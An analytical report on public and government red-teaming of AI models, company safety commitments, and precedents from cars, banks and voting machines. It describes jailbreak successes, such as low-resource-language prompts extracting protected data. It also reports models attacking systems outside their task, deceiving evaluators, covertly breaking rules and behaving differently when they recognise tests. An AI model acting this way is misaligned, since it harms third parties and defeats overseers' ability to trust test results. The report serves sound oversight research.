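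A team that can attack a model in Telugu and Gujarati is a good argument for open recruitment. One of the testers, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in *Red Teaming 2* that developers now have to worry about people with that background using ordinary language to break their models.

The team wrote a report, but the government didn't publish it. The Decoder reports that people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials had held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the evidence for that motive comes from anonymous sources. A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to release such studies under President Biden too, which suggests that the problem began before the change of government. In September 2025, eleven months after the exercise, the same tester confirmed in *unofficial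 publication* (2025) that the report had never come out. The organisers' paper that year referred to the Arlington exercise's sponsor only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although Axios had named NIST before the event.

NIST did publish *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) that November. It describes the wider pilot's television, food and travel tests, for which five organisations submitted seven applications. It is useful to people who design tests, but it doesn't replace the report on the 139 flaws.

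Company representatives attended the Arlington event, so developers could start fixing the problems immediately. A Gujarati speaker whose children used Llama had to wait ten months, until a magazine found out about them. Meanwhile, the Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan called for a very similar exercise.

### Singapore published its results

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, ran a comparable exercise in November and December 2024 with Humane Intelligence and institutes in nine Asian countries, and published its findings. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary*, the testers helped choose the questions. Before the challenge, experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in online workshops to decide which prejudices mattered most in their countries. The Indian group added caste, which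 a tester in California might well have overlooked.

In half a day, 54 of these experts then tested four models, including Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and one from Singapore's national AI programme. More than 300 other people took part online. The organisers told testers to write as ordinary users, not as attackers, and still collected 1,335 successful examples of bias, 86% of them with a single prompt. Flattering questions worked particularly well. When asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people, for example, a model might name one.

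Prompts in regional languages produced 69% of the successes, compared with 31% for English. IMDA warned that this partly reflects which languages the testers spoke best, so the figures don't measure exactly how much weaker the safeguards are outside English. But they are consistent with the Arlington findings on Llama.

A second exercise followed in January 2026, this time with Terra Systems, a private security firm, according to GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026). More than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that a participant working in English needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from one app, while the same app revealed it at once when asked in Khmer whether it knew any special words.

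The apps tested in 2026 were simulations. This makes it easier to publish everything, because no company's product looks bad, but a Cambodian bank customer learns nothing about the app on her phone.

### Who paid, and what the public received

For comparison, the company Gray Swan ran an online contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Contestants tried to make AI agents misbehave, for example by leaking confidential information. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models.

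| Exercise | Who backed it | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | The White House as sponsor; companies lent models, Scale AI built the platform, Nvidia gave the prizes and SeedAI flew in 220 students | A report and the conversations, without the vendors' names |
| Arlington, 2024 | NIST and Humane Intelligence, with access donated by companies | Press reports |
| Singapore, 2024 | IMDA, Humane Intelligence and partner institutes, with help from developers | The method, the overall results and the models' names |
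| Gray Swan, 2025 | The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Overall results; the models were anonymous during the contest |
| Singapore, 2026 | IMDA and Terra Systems, with support from Google and AI Singapore | First findings on simulated apps |

Developers supplied something essential to each of these exercises, usually the models, so organisers have the same reason to keep developers happy as voluntary state testers do.

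### Are the findings too shallow?

At DEF CON the average conversation contained only 9.4 messages, including the chatbot's replies, so a participant typically asked fewer than five questions in each. People also preferred the tasks that felt most like hacking. There were 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number, 275 about false information on citizens' rights, and only 191 about chatbots that treat people inconsistently in an effort to be fair to minorities. Public events can therefore overlook the harms to neglected groups that some people hope they will uncover.

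Scoring can correct some of this. Singapore's organisers designed theirs to reward people for covering many kinds of bias and for not repeating themselves.

Organisers can also reply that a shallow flaw does more damage than a deep one if millions of people run into it. It doesn't take six months to discover that a chatbot agrees with false premises. Specialists are better at finding out whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and few advocates of public testing want conference attendees to test for that. At a panel in February 2026, Mala Kumar of Humane Intelligence described red-teaming as structured scenarios that organisers create with subject experts, according to Digital Watch's *Driving Social Good with AI* (2026). Such an expert could be a midwife or a benefits adviser.

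DEF CON's organisers tried for more depth in 2024. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* recounts that they asked nearly 500 participants to find flaws missing from the model's "card", a document explaining what a model should do and how well it does it. Judges spent the whole weekend assessing the reports by hand, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*.

Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reported that Sven Cattell, who leads the AI Village and had just organised some public red-teaming, said afterwards that public red-teaming of a model was "not possible". He blamed the companies' documentation, not the volunteers, some of whom had found flaws as complete beginners. If a developer hasn't said clearly what its model is for, a tester can't prove that the model has failed. NIST had similar trouble even with its recipes and spoilers.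 In 111 of 741 initial judgements, its annotators couldn't determine whether an application had broken its rules.

### Free labour

Nvidia gave the top three scorers at DEF CON graphics cards worth $4,500 each. Spread across all 2,244 participants, the prizes came to about $6 per person. The American pilot rewarded people who did well online by inviting them to do more testing in Virginia. Gray Swan's contest offered $171,800 in prizes, or less than $3 per successful attack.

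The complaint that red-teaming exploits participants is weak for DEF CON, where most people had come to break things for fun. It is stronger when organisers ask people already harmed by AI to document that harm without pay for the companies that caused it. One community college student who took part in a public event worried that companies valued the data they could harvest from participants more than the feedback.

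Relying on volunteers also limits who turns up. A carer with two jobs can't spend a weekend in Las Vegas, however much she knows about how a chatbot handles disability benefits. SeedAI's 220 students, from 18 states, made up only about a tenth of the participants. Cash prizes don't solve this, since they attract people already good at attacking models. Paying everyone a flat fee for their time, as courts do with jurors, would probably bring in a more representative group.

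Organisers answer that participants get an education. Singh and colleagues found that public events help people learn to use AI while staying alert to its failures, and the humanities scholar at Arlington reported learning more than expected about how hard it is to keep such tools safe. Invited testers also avoid the legal risk of probing a product without permission. These are real benefits, but a company could teach people and also pay them. The teaching at some events has also been poor. One participant in Greenwood thought that most people in the room were beginners and that the event gave them too much too soon.

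### Good publicity

Critics also say that public events are mostly for show. A company that lends a model for a weekend can appear open to scrutiny without promising to fix anything, and politicians can share the credit. The White House post *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) presented the DEF CON event alongside the Biden administration's work to make AI safe.

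Critics can also object to how the DEF CON organisers reported their results. Employees of Google and Cohere, which had both supplied models, co-wrote the report, and the companies received it for review before publication. Google's charitable arm later supported a series of contests that Humane Intelligence ran, the first of which drew on the DEF CON data. The organisers say they did the analysis independently and needed people who understood how the models worked. Both claims may be true, but readers can't check how much the companies' review changed the report.

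They had a better reason for leaving out vendors' names. Some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied finished products with extra filters. Ranking the models would have penalized companies for supplying research models, and those companies might not have taken part again. But this only justifies not ranking them. Each company could still have published its own model's flaws and said which ones it had fixed.

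The event brought the companies some bad publicity, so it would be unfair to call it a pure publicity exercise. CyberScoop concluded that it had exposed wide gaps in the safety of models already on the market. Companies that wanted only praise could have chosen a safer setting than a public test by hackers. The stronger criticism is that they took a small public risk once and kept complete control over what they did afterwards.

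### Should the public supply data or take part in decisions?

Organisers disagree about what the public should contribute. Many developers want examples and opinions that they can turn into training data, filters or written rules. Governments want them too. NIST says the US testing centre will use attacks from another Gray Swan contest to improve its own security tests. Under this approach, the public reports problems and experts decide what to do about them. Other organisers want the public to help decide what a system should do, who should be responsible for it and whether anyone should use it.

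The journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey had much the same argument in the United States in the 1920s. Lippmann thought that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to have an informed opinion on everything, and that experts should do most of the governing. Dewey, on whom Singh and colleagues draw, thought that experts who didn't hear from ordinary people would end up serving a few. He compared the public to somebody wearing a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Most public red-teaming follows Dewey only this far, since the organisers ask people what problems they find in a system but give them no power to reject it.

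Supplying data can't deal with every harm. Many illustrators object that developers trained image generators on their work without permission or payment. They would object just as much to a generator that passed every test at DEF CON, because their complaint is about how the company made it. Similarly, a thousand patients could help improve a hospital chatbot's answers without anyone asking them whether they would rather talk to a nurse.

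Lippmann's side reasonably answers that most people have neither the time nor the desire to govern AI and would simply like somebody to protect them. Spending a weekend prompting a model doesn't qualify anyone to decide how a company should retrain it. But people can learn a great deal when they have a strong enough reason. Singh and colleagues point to the AIDS activists who influenced government-sponsored medical research in the United States without being scientists. Those activists organised themselves around a disease that was killing them, a much stronger reason than people have when they queue to try a chatbot.

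It is also hard to say who should speak for the public. People angry about Google's images of soldiers and people angry about images of all-white chief executives are all affected users, but they want opposite things. A company that picks its own panel can choose people likely to agree with it. A serious commitment to public participation would have to let affected groups choose their own representatives and give those representatives some power, such as a right to a written answer before launch. None of the exercises described here went that far.

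Singapore came closest in 2024 by letting people from each country define the harms before testing began, although most of those people were academics. IMDA now wants to automate more of the work, because human testing takes so much time and money, and plans to turn the results into benchmarks. Developers could then cheaply check every new model for the prejudices that people identified in 2024, but somebody would still have to ask the public about new prejudices.

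## Whether companies have kept their promises and acted on what testers found

Almost all the outside testing described so far happened because a developer agreed to it. Anyone who expects voluntary testing to last therefore has to show that companies keep their promises when doing so becomes inconvenient, and supporters of a law usually argue that they don't.

Since 2023, developers have let more outsiders test their systems than the law required and have fixed many of the flaws those testers found. But they have also withdrawn one important promise and have so far delivered much less than another seemed to offer.

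### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first commitment was to red-team major new models, both internally and with independent experts.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, which they drew from the wording of the eight commitments. Two of the researchers separately reviewed what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

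The companies averaged 53.3% overall and 35% on red-teaming. OpenAI had the highest overall score, 83.3%, and Apple had the lowest, 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence of it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covers all the listed risks | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
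| Sharing non-public information about risks with government | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Reporting what their models can do | 16 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising.

These scores measure what companies published, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without publishing it. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each got the point for external red-teaming but not for internal. It would be odd for a company to have outsiders attack its model without ever doing so itself, so the study probably undercounts internal testing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. But a point for external red-teaming doesn't show how long the outsiders had or whether anyone acted on what they found.

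Some of the promises were also too vague to break. The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company whose models always trailed the leader's could have kept releasing them without testing any. The September version fixed this by comparing each model with the company's own best. Neither version specified how much red-teaming was enough. When companies assessed their own compliance, they interpreted such gaps in their own favour. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty towards the commitment on outside reporting without stating that the bounty covered its AI systems, and Wang and colleagues gave it no point.

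It's even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories already worked in ways that fit the commitments. If so, their higher scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some had signed the first set, and the new signatories included xAI and several companies from outside the United States, such as France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do about them.

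Anyone could check whether the companies kept this promise, because it required them to publish a document by a deadline. About ten of the 16 had published something by the Paris summit. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not. xAI published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but delivered it about three months late.

Companies promised much less on outside testing in the Seoul text. It mentioned external red-teaming as a current best practice, but companies had to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". They also had to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", so a company that involved none could keep that promise by saying so.

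The commitments led to one public dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and published its safety information weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including the British institute, had checked the model. The commitments didn't specify whether an experimental release counted, and no official body was responsible for deciding.

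### How long testers have had

Most of the list below comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of published testing times that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. The last entry comes from *A Science of Scheming*, in which the evaluator Apollo Research summarises its findings on each model it has tested.

| Model | Outside testers | Documented time before release |
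|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual red-teamers | About two and a half months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
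| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The entries in this table aren't all alike, so they shouldn't be read as a steady decline. The red-teamers who tried GPT-4o were individual experts with access to successive versions over a long period, while METR and the British institute ran planned experiments. Many companies disclosed no testing times. Among the organised evaluators, testing times have been short since 2024, with no lasting improvement, even though the models have become far more capable and therefore take longer to test.

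Under the European Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. Of the testers listed, only METR came close to that. It first received GPT-5 four weeks before release.

Short access limits what testers can conclude. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it did not have enough time to develop the experiments it needed. In April 2025 METR warned that its tests of OpenAI's o3 had probably understated what the model could do. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

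METR also argued that testing a model just before release was not enough. It has since tried a method that doesn't depend on launch dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. No promise or law required them to go that far, which is good evidence for the view that companies will cooperate voluntarily. But the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

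### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contained probably the best-known promise to hold a model back. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It made this promise without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

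Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. The main reason it gave was that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

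This argument has some merit. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, a pause could send its customers to them and make the industry less careful overall. The invented firm refused to test alone for a similar reason. But a promise to pause whatever rivals do matters only when the rivals keep going, and that was the situation in which Anthropic withdrew it.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise or changed a policy. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any such commitment from any laboratory. In Anthropic's defence, it had revised the policy before, and it announced this change openly and gave its reasons. That is better than quietly ignoring a rule, though it is little comfort to anyone who took a job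 at the company because of the old rule.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still provides for outside scrutiny. It calls for regular risk reports and has a section on external review, which covers how the company selects reviewers and what access they get. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a dangerous model than before, but Anthropic has promised less about what it will do when they find one.

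After its February change, Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Such revisions also matter for the American state laws, which largely require a company to follow a framework that it can rewrite. California requires a company to publish and justify any important change within 30 days, but Anthropic published and explained its February change anyway.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

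On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman made a more specific promise that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, and Anthropic had just said it would admit embedded evaluators.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Outside testers had rarely had as much access as these agreements offered. Between them, the four groups would see unreleased models, training records and monitoring systems, and could talk to some of the staff responsible.

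Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's own access as "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce has six weeks and a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". NPR reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts them, they have to involve the company before any substantive conversation.

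Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. She also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator who can read only the documents it thinks to request will probably miss problems that engineers are discussing among themselves.

OpenAI disagrees that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with broader access, but it and OpenAI haven't settled the details.

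Tomek Korbak was less patient, calling Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He may hold a grudge, because OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, but he also knew the subject well. He had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but judged that they did not meet the pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention what Altman had said in September.

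As of early December, OpenAI has not kept this promise, and the best evidence is what its own evaluator wrote. It could still do so next year. Anthropic has shown that a similar promise can be kept. In October it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff employee-like access.

### What companies did with the findings

Developers have been better at fixing specific flaws than at keeping broad promises. In 2025 the US centre found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another trick to take over the user's session. OpenAI said in September that it had fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes. Anthropic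 said it had restructured its safeguards in response to a jailbreak that government testers found, rather than only blocking that attack.

These are the companies' own accounts, and companies are more likely to publicise a quick repair than a slow one. The flaws were also fairly easy to agree on, such as the one at OpenAI that could let strangers control a customer's session.

A model's general tendencies are harder to fix. In 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model strategically deceived people more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. Apollo advised against releasing that version. Anthropic changed the model before launch and said it had largely dealt with the problem. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer changing a model before release after an outside tester objected to it.

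Later that year Apollo and OpenAI tried to train such behaviour away. According to AiNews' *OpenAI and Apollo Research Tackle AI Scheming with New Evaluations*, their method reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, by up to 30 times in tests, but didn't eliminate them. The models had also become better at recognising tests, so they may have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being watched.

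### GPT-6 Astra and the model that OpenAI shelved

By the summer of 2026, testers were finding that models given a hacking exercise sometimes attacked systems outside it. The British institute documented 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The institute then looked for the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how testers gave the model a cybersecurity task inside a simulation, so that nothing it did could reach a real system. They turned off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

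GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack on a simulated software project outside its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never had, on a smaller set of tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that clearer instructions reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one, UK AISI told the model plainly that anything not listed was off limits, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Such instructions are useful to anyone who deploys the model, but they are a weak safeguard because the model still carried out full attacks in about one run in twelve.

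The 29.2% was measured in artificial scenarios with the filters off, so it is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. The institute also warned that the model might have acted differently because it recognised the simulation.

OpenAI's own tests had led it to a different conclusion. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be right, since they come from different tests. But a customer who read only OpenAI's account would have thought the new model simply behaved better.

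The customer would also have had the model for more than three weeks before the British results came out. OpenAI published its safety documents for Astra on 3 September, and the institute published its report on the 28th. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed the model's hacking abilities as "critical" and said it needed safeguards against both malicious users and the model acting without permission. It kept the model on the market after the institute's report and continued to work with the institute, which again tested with the safeguards disabled and published its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 1 December. The testers therefore kept their access after an embarrassing report, though people who worry about voluntary state testing might have expected them to lose it.

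On the day the institute published its findings, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

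This is the strongest evidence that a developer will hold back a frontier model because of a bad test result. None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared had led a developer to do so. Holding the model back put OpenAI at a disadvantage as rivals released models throughout the autumn, although it had a replacement within weeks.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra after its own staff tested the model against the company's own standard and got a bad result. It had kept GPT-6 Astra on sale despite a bad result from an outside tester. The two cases aren't a fair comparison, because holding back a model is easier than recalling one, and the internal results may have been worse. They don't show whether OpenAI would cancel a launch if an outside tester objected and its own staff did not.

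### What a clean result can't show

A little arithmetic shows how often a model could still fail after testers have found nothing.

Suppose testers run 300 trials of a model and see no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the testers can conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives this approximate upper limit.) If the model handles ten million similar requests a day, that still allows for up to 100,000 failures daily. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the testers have only about a 3% chance of seeing a failure in 300 trials, but the public will encounter about a thousand failures a day.

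This assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers keep looking for the unusual request that works, so the average failure rate may be a poor guide to what they will find. A model that detects when it is being tested is a worse problem, because running more trials doesn't help if it behaves differently in all of them.

Apollo met this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in only 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days for its evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI partly accepted this six days after release, when it added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

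If an attack fails when a tester repeats it after a fix, the company has blocked that attack, but a slightly different one may still work. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has fixed everything its testers found while remaining vulnerable to similar attacks. That claim sounds impressive, but it is easier to make when the company gave testers too little time to find much.

### What would settle it

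The disagreement would be much smaller if companies published a list of the serious findings they had received from outsiders, with the date of each report, what they changed, and whether the same tester had checked the repair. They could leave out the details of the attack. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar public report on each promise six months after it is made, and praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its promises with what it has done. The page is the company's own account, but outsiders can check each entry.

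Under the Accord, each of the six companies should hire an outside auditor by 31 December, which will be a new test of whether they keep their promises. Missing that date would be a bad sign, because hiring an auditor costs little and delays nothing.

Meeting the December deadline would show less, because a company could do so by pointing to an evaluator it already has. OpenAI already considers its November agreements part of keeping the Accord. It would be more informative to know whether each company names its auditor and publishes the terms, and whether the auditor may attack the models or only read the paperwork. The auditors have no deadline, as Stan notes, so a company could hire one in December and still have no findings by summer.

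The most convincing evidence that voluntary commitments work would be a company delaying a launch because an outside auditor objected, even though its own staff were satisfied and a rival was about to release. If several auditors report serious problems over the next year and every model still comes out on schedule, the case for a law will be much stronger.

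## How outside testing became routine in other industries

Carmakers, banks, voting-machine makers and software companies now routinely face outside testing, though on very different terms. Some of them fought it for years. Their histories show what overcame the resistance and how long it took, usually a decade or more.

### Cars

In 1966 journalists revealed that General Motors had spied on Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the safety of American cars. *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*, a 2021 article, calls this revelation the most likely turning point on the way to the first federal safety standards. Those standards required cars to protect a dummy in a 30 mph crash into a barrier, and carmakers had little reason to do better. Joan Claybrook ran the federal road-safety agency in the late 1970s. In a speech posted online by NRSPP,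 an Australian road-safety programme, she said the president of General Motors told her in 1978 that his company tested its cars at only 31 mph.

Claybrook couldn't raise the crash-test speed required by law, because the rule had just come out after ten years of argument. So the agency crashed cars at 35 mph, at which a car carries about 36% more energy than at the required 30 mph, and published the results by make and model. It had no budget for these tests and paid for them with money meant for enforcing the rule.

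Japanese carmakers, whose small cars had done badly in the tests, began improving them almost at once. American carmakers complained to Claybrook's boss about *The Car Book*, a free booklet of the results. Most of the cars in it had failed, and 450,000 viewers of a television show had requested copies.

Car executives had told Jack Gillis, who wrote the booklet, that safety didn't sell. His focus groups suggested that buyers did care about safety, but assumed that the government kept unsafe cars off the market and that all cars were equally safe.

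When the Reagan administration stopped publishing the booklet, Gillis left the agency and published it himself. He could do that because the test results were public records.

The next big push came from insurers, who save money when fewer people are hurt. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers founded in 1959, began rating cars itself, using a harder test in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. At first, about half of the cars got one of the two lowest grades, according to IIHS's *Who we are*. Virtually all have earned the top grade in that test since the 2013 model year.

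Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that the institute's tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compared death rates in top-rated cars and other cars, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of top-rated cars had never grown. They value the lives saved at $538 billion, while insurers contributed $600 million to the institute and its sister organisation. All three researchers work for the institute, and they didn't adjust for factors such as the driver's age or the car's weight. Federal rules and ratings may also have saved some of these lives. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the benefit would be about 90 times the cost.

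Carmakers also learned to design for the test. After the institute introduced a harder frontal test in 2012, some of them strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side being tested, so in 2017 it began testing the passenger's side too. The federal ratings were slower to change. For the 2020 model year, 73% of the cars tested got five stars and nearly all the rest got four. Florida Bulldog (2019) reported that the agency proposed tougher ratings in 2015 but later withdrew them with the support of a carmakers' trade group, which said they lacked valid test procedures. According to NTSB's *Automobile Safety Rating System Is Failing Consumers* (2022), the head of the US transport safety board said in 2022 that the federal ratings programme was approaching "near irrelevance".

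For decades the federal ratings also left out pedestrian safety, while Europe's included it. Ratings that work by persuading buyers tend to protect the people inside the car.

### Banks

In June 2013 a committee of the Bank of England recommended a programme to test how well the core of the financial system could withstand cyberattacks. Silicon UK's *UK Banks Told To Test Cyber Attack Resilience* reported that thieves attacked Barclays and Santander that year, in both cases with the help of somebody posing as an IT worker. The Bank first responded to the recommendation by asking firms to fill in a questionnaire about their defences. When Andrew Gracie, a Bank executive, introduced a new test called CBEST, he pointed out that the questionnaire was a self-assessment. Gracie (2014), in *Managing cyber risk*, said that taking part in CBEST would be voluntary.

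By September 2015 the Bank's directors were worried about that. Gracie told them that supervisors had made participation "a clear expectation" and that it was becoming "close to mandatory for the bigger firms", according to the Bank of England's *Meeting of the Court of Directors* (2015). Britain thus got large banks to accept red-teaming without a specific law. A bank can refuse its supervisor's request, but the supervisor also decides how much capital the bank must hold.

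The Bank of England's 2024 guide, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, explains the testing procedure. The regulator asks a bank to undergo a test, and the bank hires two accredited companies. One works out who would probably attack the bank and how, and the other carries out those attacks on the bank's live systems. Only a few staff know about the test, so everyone else reacts as they would to a real attack. The process takes 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for the attack stage. The regulator normally gets unredacted reports and then checks that the bank makes its repairs.

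The public learns much less. Until 2023, the regulators shared results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). They now publish an annual summary that doesn't name the banks. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* covers 13 assessments, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics. After more than a decade of testing, they still got in through basic weaknesses such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, and login details that staff had saved in spreadsheets. The summary doesn't estimate how many real thefts the tests prevented, so outsiders can't tell whether CBEST has been worth the money.

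The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018, after a series of thefts through the SWIFT payment network and attacks on three large Dutch banks (Paganini, 2018, *European Central Bank announced a framework for cyber attack simulation*). It was also voluntary. Testers had completed more than 100 TIBER tests by April 2023 (European Central Bank, 2023, *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted*).

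By then the European Union had passed the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Financial institutions that regulators select must undergo such a test at least every three years, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025) explains. The largest banks have to use outside testers. The law could rely on a method that testers had already tried on real banks during the voluntary years, and the European Central Bank adopted that method, TIBER-EU, for the compulsory tests.

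### Voting machines

Florida's disputed punch cards in the 2000 presidential election led Congress to give states more than $3 billion to improve their elections, and many bought electronic voting machines. Manufacturers paid laboratories to certify the machines. In 2003 computer scientists at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities examined source code that Diebold, a large manufacturer, had left on an open website. They found a voter with a home-made smart card could vote repeatedly. Diebold replied that the researchers had studied outdated code.

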